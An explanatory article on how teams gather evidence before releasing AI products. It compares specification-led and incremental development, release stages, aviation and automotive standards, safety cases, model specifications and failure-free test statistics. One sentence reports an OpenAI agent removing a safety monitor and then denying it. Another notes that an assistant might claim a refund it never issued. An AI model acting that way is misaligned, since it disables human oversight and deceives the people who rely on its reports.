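# Evidence standards for releasing AI products built by incremental development

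## Two ways of building software, and how each shows that it is ready

Software developers have two established ways of deciding that a product is ready for use. In specification-led engineering, they first specify what the system must and must not do, then build it and accept it once they have shown that it meets the specification. In incremental development, they make a small change, measure what happens, keep or drop the change, and repeat, releasing a version when its measured results look good enough. Both ways are old. Work on SAGE, an American air-defence system, had pushed engineers towards fixed stages by 1956, and some programmers were recommending incremental work in the 1960s.

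Products that use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from examples, are usually developed incrementally. Their developers seldom have a complete specification to check against, so they decide whether to release a product based on tests, trials and observation of the product in use. A product that drives a car needs much more of this evidence than one that recommends shoes.

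### Building to a specification

Winston Royce's 1970 paper *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* set out the sequence now called the waterfall model. A team settles the requirements for the whole system, then those for the software, then analyses the problem, designs the program, codes it, tests it and hands it over for operation. Once the requirements are settled, the team has a firm baseline to return to when a later step goes wrong.

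Royce wrote that the plain sequence is "risky and invites failure" because testing comes last, and until then the program's timing and storage use are only calculated. Poor results at that point can force a redesign that breaks the original requirements, with overruns of up to 100% in schedule or cost. Royce still judged the approach sound and proposed repairs: an early preliminary design, a pilot version before the real one, planned testing, formal customer involvement along the way, and extensive documentation. Royce expected $5 million of hardware to need a 30-page specification, and $5 million of software to need one of more than a thousand pages.

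Here, the proof of readiness is a complete set of checks. Royce wrote that, as a customer, he would refuse delivery until every logic path through the program had run at least once with a numerical check, though he conceded that some people thought this nearly impossible for a large program. *Product Validation*, a chapter of NASA's systems engineering handbook, calls for objective evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in the requirements. Checking that a system meets its specification is called verification.

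The same chapter also requires validation, which means checking that the system does what its users and surroundings need, whatever the specification says. Where possible, the future operators do this in the setting where the system will work. A product can meet its specification and still fail validation. Suppose a shop specifies a returns page that must produce a printable label within two seconds. The page does so every time, but customers who own no printer cannot return anything. NASA's remedy is to talk to users early and often, because failing validation late in a project means redesign and sometimes cancellation. NASA's *SEH 5.0 Product Realization* describes an iterative process in which paper studies and models go through the same checks before any hardware exists.

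### Building by measurement

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, has argued for building software incrementally in a long series of letters to developers. In *Building Machine Learning Systems is More Debugging Than Development*, Ng advises them to build a rough prototype quickly and spend most of their time finding out where it falls short, because nobody knows beforehand what the data contain or what a generative model will produce. One example is a system that sorts a shop's customer emails by department, looks up product information and drafts a reply for an employee to edit. A person could do each of those steps, so the developer can compare the system's work on each with a person's and focus on the step where the system falls furthest short.

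Generative models make errors harder to predict. A classifier that answers yes or no can be wrong in two ways. Ng points out in *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1* (2025) that a system that reads invoices can take the wrong due date, total or currency, or confuse the payer with the biller. On this view, it is therefore better to look at a handful of outputs before writing the error measures.

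*A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) gives an example from Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for the apartment-rental business. The team read and annotated dozens of conversations and found that the assistant mishandled dates 66% of the time, such as in requests for a tour "two weeks from now". They wrote tests for this fault and worked on it until the assistant handled dates correctly 95% of the time. Husain also recommends planning around the number of experiments instead of features, because a team cannot promise a feature by a set date if it does not yet know whether the feature is possible.

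Husain is a consultant who teaches courses on evaluation, the case is a client's success, and there is no team that worked from a specification to compare it with. The requirement "handle relative dates correctly" is also easy to write down once somebody has seen the failures. Still, the case shows that reading real conversations revealed the fault, and that the team could then use measurements to fix it.

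Such a team submits a release candidate for approval, the exact version under consideration. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, defines a version of an AI product as a combination of code, data, data-preparation rules, model, prompt (the standing written instructions to a language model) and computing environment, and treats behaviour as a function of the whole combination. Alenezi replaces the list of "shall" statements with a set of test cases, D; measures m₁, m₂ and so on, such as accuracy or cost; and a threshold τ for each measure. A candidate is acceptable if every measure, taken on D, meets its threshold.

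The team estimates this from a finite sample, so the release check can be wrong. Alenezi calls a release check sound at level δ if the probability that it accepts an unacceptable candidate is at most δ. A pass therefore has an error rate, and it holds only for inputs that resemble D.

### Why a learned component rarely has a complete specification

Sculley, Holt and colleagues observed in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers turn to machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the desired behaviour in program logic without drawing on outside data. A bank that cannot write down a rule for spotting fraud, for example, collects past transactions, which serve as the specification. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) cites the software researcher Christian Kästner for the point that a learning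 algorithm can be free of bugs and the resulting behaviour still wrong. The fault then lies in what the model learned from the data, so checking the code line by line would not find it.

Many outputs also have no agreed right answer. Careful people can disagree about whether a reply to an angry customer was apologetic enough. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover those criteria by grading. Husain describes this as "criteria drift", a term from work by Shreya Shankar and colleagues. Phillip Carter of the software company Honeycomb noticed, while reviewing an assistant's database queries, that he had judged borderline cases inconsistently. If he had written a specification before that review, he would have had to set standards that he did not yet know he held.

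A change to one part of a machine-learning system can also affect the rest, which Sculley and colleagues sum up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a team alters one input to a model, the weights of all the others may shift. Improving one component can make the whole system worse if its remaining errors now coincide with those of neighbouring components.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models meet requirements that their prompts leave out. For each of three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), they drew up 20 plausible requirements, wrote prompts that stated ten of them, and checked the outputs against all 20. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. For requirements that apply only under some condition, such as a weather warning, the figure was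 22.9%.

Updates to the model then caused regressions, meaning that things that worked in the old version failed in the new one. Large regressions, of more than 20%, affected 5.9% of the unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. One minor update of OpenAI's GPT-4o made its answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as the prompts grew longer. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages have probably changed, but whoever updates the model can still change any behaviour that the developer left to its defaults.

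Specifications have nevertheless returned to incremental work. In *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software* (2026), Ng describes a coding agent that starts from a product specification and iterates within minutes, while the developer and outsiders give feedback in slower loops. A letter the following month, in The Batch's *Restoration of Claude Fable 5, Gemini's Video Dev Engine*, ranks writing the specification or the test set among the hardest tasks for many AI systems. For a learned component, the specification or test set is largely developed through iteration and grows with each failure somebody finds.

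### One candidate, from stored conversations to live use

In a hypothetical example, an online shop has a customer-service assistant that answers messages about orders and can issue refunds of up to $100. It handles 20,000 conversations a day. The team's release candidate combines a newer language model with a reworded refund policy.

| Step | Who receives the candidate's answers | What the team wants to know |
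|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Nobody outside the team | Does it handle the cases the team already knows about? |
| Shadow run | Nobody outside the team | What would it have answered to today's real messages? |
| Canary | A few customers, briefly | Does anything break? |
| A/B test | A randomly chosen group | Does it serve customers better than the old version? |
| Full release | Everyone | Does it cope with full load and every kind of customer? |
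| Live monitoring | Everyone, for as long as it runs | Does it still work now that circumstances have changed? |

Offline evaluation is a test run on stored or invented inputs before any user sees the output. For a refund request, the team checks that the assistant verified the customer's identity, kept the refund within $100 and recorded it in the shop's database, since the assistant could announce a refund without issuing one. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, published in January 2026, outlines a nearly identical test. It also recommends running each case several times, because the same model can succeed once and fail the next time. If attempts are independent, an assistant that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75 cubed). Offline evaluation can give the team false confidence, because customers may word their requests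 differently from the test cases.

In a shadow run, the team feeds live messages to the candidate but sends customers only the old version's replies. Google's *Canarying Releases*, which calls this technique traffic teeing, warns that it works poorly when the two versions share stored data, because one can interfere with the other. In our shop, the candidate must not actually issue refunds, or customers would get their money twice. A customer's second message also responds to the old version's first reply, so after one exchange the candidate is in a conversation that it would have steered differently.

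So the team has to test the candidate on some customers. In a staged rollout, the team releases the candidate to a growing share of users and checks it before each increase. The small first stage is called the canary. With 5% of traffic, the candidate handles 1,000 conversations a day. If it fails in a fifth of them, 200 customers a day have a bad experience, instead of the 4,000 who would in a full release. These failures add only one percentage point to the failure rate across the whole shop, which ordinary noise may hide, so Google tells teams to measure the canary separately and compare it with the remaining traffic. If the canary looks bad, the team returns users to the previous version, which is called a rollback.

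An A/B test randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares the results. Google calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", and the mechanism is much the same, but teams use a canary to catch breakage within hours or days. They use an A/B test to detect modest differences in outcomes, such as the share of customers who do not have to write again, and Anthropic says a clear result takes days or weeks. The team also watches guardrail metrics, which are measures that must not get worse, such as complaints.

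In December, after full release, the shop switches couriers, and many customers write in about customs charges. The software hasn't changed, but the system now faces drift, a change over time in the inputs it receives or in the right answers to them. The team detects drift through live monitoring, but only after customers have run into the problem, and often without a correct answer to grade the system's output against.

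Anthropic compares the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one layer stops what slipped through another. That works only if the layers detect different problems. If the offline test, the canary and the A/B test all count closed tickets as successes, an assistant that refuses valid refund requests could pass all three. Frequent releases also leave less time for testing. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* mentions up to 70 launches in some weeks, and a team that releases daily cannot give each version its own week-long canary.

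### Whether, to whom, and when to withdraw

A release involves three decisions, and teams that treat them as one tend to argue about different decisions without realizing it. The first is whether to release the candidate at all. The second is who gets it, which could be 5% of customers, customers in one country, or everyone but with an employee approving each refund. The third is what would make the team withdraw it, such as a complaint rate twice that of the old version for an hour, and who may do so outside working hours. It is best to write down the third decision before the release, because a team that has just launched something is likely to find reasons to dismiss bad results.

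The evidence a release needs depends on how many people will receive it and how readily it will be withdrawn. Modest evidence may be enough for a narrow release that will be withdrawn quickly if problems appear, but far too little for a release to everyone. A working rollback limits the damage but doesn't show that the earlier decisions were sound, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a GPT-4o update within days of shipping it.

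How much evidence to require before the first customer sees the candidate depends on the consequences of failure. In *How to Reduce Risk and Uncertainty in AI Projects*, Ng recommends iteration where a launch gives useful feedback and each attempt takes little money and time. Ng gives two examples that don't meet these conditions, a drug submitted for approval and a space telescope that nobody can reach to repair. These examples concern the developer's money and time, but failures also harm users. A rough estimate of that harm is n × p × h, where n is the number of conversations before withdrawal, p is the chance of failure in each, and h is the harm that remains after the shop has put right what it can. Canaries and quick rollbacks reduce n, and better testing before release reduces p, but none of these measures reduces h.

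For a wrong delivery date, h is close to zero because an apology and a voucher settle the matter. But the assistant might also, once in 50,000 conversations, give a customer's home address to someone impersonating that customer. A week of the 5% canary covers 7,000 conversations and would most likely include no such case. After full release, there would be one every two and a half days on average, and a rollback would not make the disclosed addresses private again. Google concedes in a footnote that its arithmetic for canaries covers availability and leaves out incidents such as data leaks.

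The shop can avoid this problem by removing the learned component's access to the address and having ordinary code release it only after an identity check. Engineers can specify and verify that code in Royce's manner while the assistant's tone and wording keep changing every week. A driverless car can't be separated so easily, because the learned component does much of the dangerous work. Its developers may have to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, before they let the public near it.

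## Specifications, verification and safety cases

Aviation has the longest experience of accepting software because it meets a specification. Airliner manufacturers normally satisfy regulators by following DO-178C, guidance that the American standards organization RTCA published in 2011. Car makers follow ISO 26262, an international standard first published that year. In both industries, a good test result is only part of the evidence. The manufacturer must also show which requirement each test came from and how much of the code the tests ran.

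### From a requirement to the code and back

Under DO-178C, engineers divide the requirements for an aircraft system into requirements for its software, then divide those again until a programmer can code from them. They record which requirement each piece of code serves and which tests check each requirement. These records show any requirement that has no test and any code that serves no requirement.

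The amount of work depends on the worst effect a failure could have. DO-178C has five levels, each with its own number of objectives, which are things the manufacturer must show.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to matter on its own |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, both ways |
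| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of code |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount of code |

Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code the tests run. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. Suppose the online shop's refund code pays out if the customer's identity is confirmed, the amount is at most $100 and the order has no earlier refund. One successful refund may run every statement, which would be enough for level C. Level B also requires a refusal. Level A requires one success and three refusals, each caused by failing a different condition. That makes four tests, compared with eight for every combination. With ten conditions, the minimum is 11 tests instead of 1,024.

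ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the driver could avoid harm. The three ratings combine into a level from A to D. A hazard reaches D only with the worst rating on all three, and each step down on any of them lowers the level by one. A fault that could kill at motorway speed therefore drops from D to C if drivers can normally recover from it. A driverless car can't get this reduction because it has no driver to recover from the fault.

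Researchers dispute what this work proves about safety. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, point out that DO-178C attaches no failure rate to its levels, although regulators want some aircraft equipment to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, object that regulators set an extreme target, then certify products on weaker grounds because nobody can show that a product meets the target. In their view, careful development is evidence that a program may have no faults, but not of how often it would fail if it had one. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and that such a fault would cause one failure in 10,000 hours. The overall chance of failure is then one in a million per hour, a thousand times the target.

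Daniels and Tudor reply that in nearly 30 years, no airliner in passenger service was lost because software developed to this guidance failed to implement its requirements. That record makes the strictest reading of Littlewood and Strigini's objection hard to defend for aircraft. But it reflects the whole industry, including its trained crews, backup systems and accident investigators, and there is no comparison fleet whose software was developed without the guidance. It also leaves out accidents in which the requirements themselves were wrong.

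### Why code coverage reveals little about a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output by multiplying and adding long lists of learned numbers called weights. The code that does this is short and has few branches, so one photograph of an empty road may run every line. Tests can therefore reach full code coverage without showing the network a pedestrian, and a network with random weights, which recognizes nothing, would get the same coverage.

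Alenezi points out that behaviour depends on code, data and model together, but test coverage measures only the code. The records that link requirements to code also fail, because an engineer generally can't point to the weights that make a car stop for a pedestrian with an umbrella, or pick out weights that serve no requirement.

In 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed measuring test coverage by counting the neurons (the network's units of calculation) that tests activate, instead of the lines of code they run, and looking for tests that activate neurons earlier tests left inactive. However, Harel-Canada and colleagues found in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage could produce tests that found fewer defects. Covering every combination of neurons is infeasible, because 300 neurons that are each either on or off have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.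 Developers of learned components therefore have to base their argument on the inputs they tested and how well those inputs represent conditions on the road.

### Software that met its requirements and killed

Daniels and Tudor describe several accidents in which software did exactly what its requirements specified. In 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw. Its spoilers and thrust reversers, which help it stop, deployed late because a requirement prevented them from deploying until both main landing-gear legs registered the aircraft's weight. The worst of the accidents were the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

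Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, which changed its handling when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that tilted the tailplane to push the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage showed the aircraft at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor gave a false reading, so MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

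Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported that year that Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognize and counter it. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tailplane as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that might cause the movement. The test pilots therefore never experienced the shaking control column and the false speed and altitude warnings that came with that failure, all of which the accident crews faced at once.

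Verification also failed in one respect. Boeing's specification called for an alert on every MAX when the two angle sensors disagreed, but the delivered software showed it only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for an optional display. Boeing discovered this in 2017. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert as a contributing factor because it might have helped mechanics find the bad sensor after an earlier flight. Better checks against the specification would have caught the missing alert, but not MCAS's dependence on one sensor, which matched the specification. In 2020, a US House committee concluded that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed because an aircraft model that complied with it had crashed twice in five months.

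Extra rigour in later stages of development does little to correct an error in the requirements. Daniels and Tudor recount a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programmers independently wrote versions of the same program. The versions failed together more often than chance would explain. The programmers had also all received the same requirements, so any mistake in those would have affected every version.

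Formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check requirements and code, can expose contradictory or incomplete requirements. In a 2018 trial at Warwick University, organizers planted 48 errors in the requirements and designs of six car functions. Human reviewers, a commercial tool and a formal-methods tool from Tudor's company all found the 48, and Tudor's tool found another that nobody had planted. Tudor's tool was also 60–80% faster, in one case taking 10 hours instead of 52. But the organizers could plant only errors they had thought of. A check for contradictions would also have missed Boeing's assumption about pilots, which contradicted nothing else in the specification.

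### Hazards without a fault, and the safety case

ISO 21448, published as a full standard in 2022, covers hazards that arise even when all of a car's parts work as designed. A camera facing low sun might mistake a white lorry for sky, or a driver might trust a lane-keeping system enough to fall asleep. The standard classifies driving situations as known or unknown, and as safe or hazardous. Developers reduce the known hazards by changing the design or restricting where the car may drive, and look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and road tests. This resembles incremental development because each discovery adds to the specification. Since nobody can count the hazards that remain unknown, the developer has to argue that the residual risk, the risk left after all safeguards, is acceptable.

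UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires developers to write a safety case, which is a documented argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Developers can choose their design and test methods, but the case must cover a long list of subjects and be independently assessed. They must also keep measuring whether its assumptions hold on the road. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published its approach to a safety case.

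A safety case has claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. A small one could cover the online shop's assistant, which must not reveal a customer's home address to an impostor:

- **Claim:** Nobody who fails the identity check can obtain a customer's address from the assistant.
- **Argument:** The language model can reveal only what it has received, and the address database sends it an address only after the customer passes the check.
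- **Evidence:** An engineer has reviewed the database's access settings, the check has passed its four level-A tests, and testers posing as customers failed to extract an address in 5,000 conversations.
- **Objection:** The model also reads couriers' delivery notes so that it can locate parcels, and these often contain a street and house number.

The objection defeats the argument even though all the evidence is true, because the model has another source for the address. The 5,000 conversations wouldn't reveal this if none of the testers asked about a delivery. The shop could use ordinary code to remove addresses from the notes, then test that code and revise the argument. The claim also doesn't cover impostors who pass the identity check, so the shop needs a second claim about how often that happens.

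Writing the argument down makes a gap like this easier to spot, provided someone is looking for it. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork. People who already believe a claim are less likely to find objections to it, which is a good reason for UL 4600's independent assessor.

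### Criteria that change as people grade

Engineers can at least agree on whether a car hit something, but people evaluating a language model's output must also decide what counts as a failure, and they often change their minds while grading.

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports a study in which nine practitioners marked a language model's outputs good or bad. The model extracted names from 100 tweets, and a tool called EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote automatic checks for them. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for instance, first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another two had the same rule against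 hashtags but disagreed about whether "#Nike" should yield "Nike" or nothing. EvalGen wrote the same check for both, which suited only one of them.

Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. The hashtag case illustrates it well, because the question hadn't occurred to the participants until they saw an example. The proper-noun case is more worrying, because the participants relaxed the standard to fit what the model could do. The study was small, with nine participants, all programmers, in sessions of about an hour. It had no comparison group that worked out its criteria carefully beforehand.

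A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024), found the same drift in nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts, ordinary users and five language models wrote criteria before and after seeing outputs, and the criteria changed between the two stages. After seeing the outputs, all three groups also wrote criteria about features that the outputs already contained, which risks building a flawed answer's faults into the test. Experts often wrote their criteria about facts and misconceptions from the prompt alone. That is a good reason to ask them before they see any outputs, even if they will revise their criteria afterwards.

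Graders' standards can also shift between rounds of grading. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a two-wave study in which people rated AI-generated research ideas, along with a control idea that appeared in both waves. Any change in the control idea's rating had to come from the raters, so the researchers could correct for it before judging whether the system had improved. A team comparing a release candidate with last month's version can do the same by mixing some old outputs into the new batch. If the team relaxes a criterion partway through, it should regrade both versions.

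### Written specifications for language models

OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a specification for its models' behaviour, since 2024. It contains a few firm rules, many defaults that developers or users can override, and an order of authority for conflicting instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour. OpenAI releases models that it knows depart from their specification, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must meet its specification before delivery.

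Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. They picked out 225 clauses and wrote 596 prompts to test them, roughly as DO-178C links requirements to tests. Another model graded each answer from 1 to 7, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance. Scores rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, while the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The prompts average fewer than three per clause and cover only ordinary text conversations. A breach of a safety rule carries the same weight in the score as a clumsy answer. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading much into the absolute scores. They also found that the grader did better with a short note on what each prompt was testing, although in theory the Spec should have been enough.

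Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched an earlier version of the Spec for contradictions. They generated over 410,000 requests in which two values conflict, such as following a user's instructions and giving honest business advice, and collected answers from twelve models from four companies. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and they measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. They reasoned that if OpenAI's models respond to a request in very different ways and every response breaks the Spec, there may be no response that complies.

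All five OpenAI models failed 1.1% of the time in a random sample of requests, and 5.1% of the time on requests where they disagreed strongly. Some of the failures came from conflicts within the Spec. It required models to assume good intentions and also to avoid enabling harm, so for certain research questions both helping and refusing broke a rule.

These rates depend heavily on the three language models used as judges. In the group with the most disagreement, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. The judges' agreement scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They split over a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution at a parent's request, in which one judge found no false statement while another rated the omission as inaccurate. The five models also come from one company and might share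 a training fault. The individual contradictions are therefore stronger evidence than the percentages. The judges' disagreement is also useful because it identifies clauses that a developer can't reliably test against.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. The most basic is being faithful to what people intend, and the others are limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and taking care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company also retired most of its detailed style rules, leaving models to adapt to people's preferences (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The models still do not fully follow the Spec. A week before the reorganization, OpenAI disclosed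 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Spec similar in substance to the old one. He points out that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases. Broad values probably help a model in situations that nobody foresaw, but they are harder to turn into a test that two graders would score alike. Control of side effects also moved from a rule that nobody can override to one that users can. The October 2025 version illustrated the risk of side effects with a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses every file.

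These defaults fill the gaps in the prompt of a company that builds on such a model. If the company relied on one of the retired style rules without writing it down, the next model could cause a regression. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes between evidence from a model's behaviour and evidence about its developer's processes. The company can gather behavioural evidence itself by testing the model, but it depends on the developer for evidence about processes, which makes up much of what DO-178C requires.

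### Proving safety against a model of the world

Some researchers want stronger evidence than tests can give. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes proving that an AI system is safe. This requires a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a formal specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification.

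Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second and must never hit a standing person whom it detects from a metre away. If the world model specifies a floor friction coefficient of at least 0.4, the robot needs at most v²/2μg, or about half a metre, to stop. Ignoring reaction time, an engineer can prove that it always stops in time. But if someone spills oil and friction falls to 0.1, the robot needs about two metres to stop and hits the person, even though the proof is still valid for the friction it assumed.

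The main objection to the proposal is that a proof covers the model, and the real world may differ from it. The chance of harm is at most ε + δ, where ε is the chance of harm that the proof allows within the model, and δ is the chance that reality falls outside it. A better proof can reduce ε to zero but does not change δ. There is little data on the size of δ, even for ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

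Supporters reply that the model can be cautious without being exact. The engineer could allow for friction as low as 0.05 and accept a slower robot, or prove a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The robot could also measure wheel slip and slow to a crawl when the floor no longer matches the model. This is a good answer for the robot, because engineers know which physical quantities matter and can measure most of them. It still depends on the engineers having thought of oil and the robot noticing the spill in time to stop.

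The reply is much weaker for a system that talks to people. An engineer needs to model only the shop's own software to prove that the address database never releases an address before the identity check. Proving that the assistant never gives a customer harmful advice would require a formal definition of harm and a model of what the customer will do with the advice.

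## How much a run of failure-free tests can prove

When a team can't prove that a system is safe, it can run the system many times and count the failures. If there are none, how low a failure rate the team can infer depends on the number of runs, and showing that failures are rare takes a very large number.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A team can rule out any failure rate that would have made its clean run very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means 5%, the highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

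(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

Showing that a failure rate is under 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 failure-free trials. The testers tried to extract an address from the online shop's assistant in 5,000 conversations and failed every time, but this showed only that fewer than about 1 in 1,700 such attempts succeed. An impostor who uses a program to make 2,000 attempts might still get an address.

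A product also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it will get through 300,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate must be about 1 in 2.8 million. A single failure in n trials raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Measuring the failure rate takes far more trials than showing that it is below a limit. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures, estimates that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million runs.

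The rule assumes that the trials are independent and represent real use, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the team recognizes every failure. A team that asks 300 questions 1,000 times each gets 300,000 answers but learns little about how the system would handle a new question. If the grader misses half the failures, the true limit doubles to 6/n. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the judging of results had become more important.

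Such a test is practical under favourable conditions. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calculates that 99% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 failure-free demands. The paper also reports that engineers ran a test of this size on the protection software of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. That software acts only when the reactor needs shutting down, so each demand is a short, separate event that engineers can simulate.

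### Ten billion hours

Aircraft controls run continuously and have much stricter targets. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait for the first failure, but not by enough:

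| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also weak evidence. If testers set their threshold to wrongly reject a good system 5% of the time, a test that stops at the first failure will accept a system ten times worse about half the time. Waiting for three failures reduces the chance of accepting the worse system to about 2%, but takes 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

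Reliability growth models seem to offer a shortcut by extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix each fault. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, A1, the failure rate fell from 0.98 per input at the first recorded stage of debugging to 0.00077 at the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, which implies that each fix divides the failure rate by about four.

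If the system receives ten inputs a second, a ten-hour mission has 360,000 inputs, and the target becomes 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ failures per input. The line reaches this rate after 23 bugs. But the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 10¹⁴ inputs, so testers running the program at its normal speed would wait about 340,000 years to find it. For the other five programs, the wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. If the system instead received one input a minute and tests ran 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last necessary bug in A1 would still take 42 years.

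These figures are probably too optimistic. The line extends more than eleven orders of magnitude beyond the last measurement, and A1 was already improving more slowly than the line. Its last three fixes divided the failure rate by only 1.2, 1.8 and 1.5.

### Why testing and fixing yields less and less

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows the same slowdown in data from a command and control system. It uses a reliability growth model to estimate the average time to the next failure at various points in debugging, and compares each estimate with the total testing time up to that point.

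| Failures so far | Total testing time (seconds) | Estimated time to next failure (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, testing time grew nearly twelvefold while reliability improved less than fourfold, because faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, and fixing them helps a great deal. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one lowers the failure rate by less. In data on large IBM systems that E. N. Adams published in 1984, about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of running. A user with one machine can ignore such a fault, but a company with 5,000 machines would see it about once a year.

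A fix can also introduce a new fault of any severity. Most reliability growth models assume perfect fixes or average out the setbacks. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems reach a point where another fix is as likely to harm reliability as to improve it.

They also worked out what a clean run predicts. Suppose an observer begins with no opinion about a program and treats every failure rate as equally likely. If the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another t hours is

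t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for another t₀, and about a 9% chance of doing so for another 10t₀. The same starting assumption gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t₀, which agrees with the 3/n rule.

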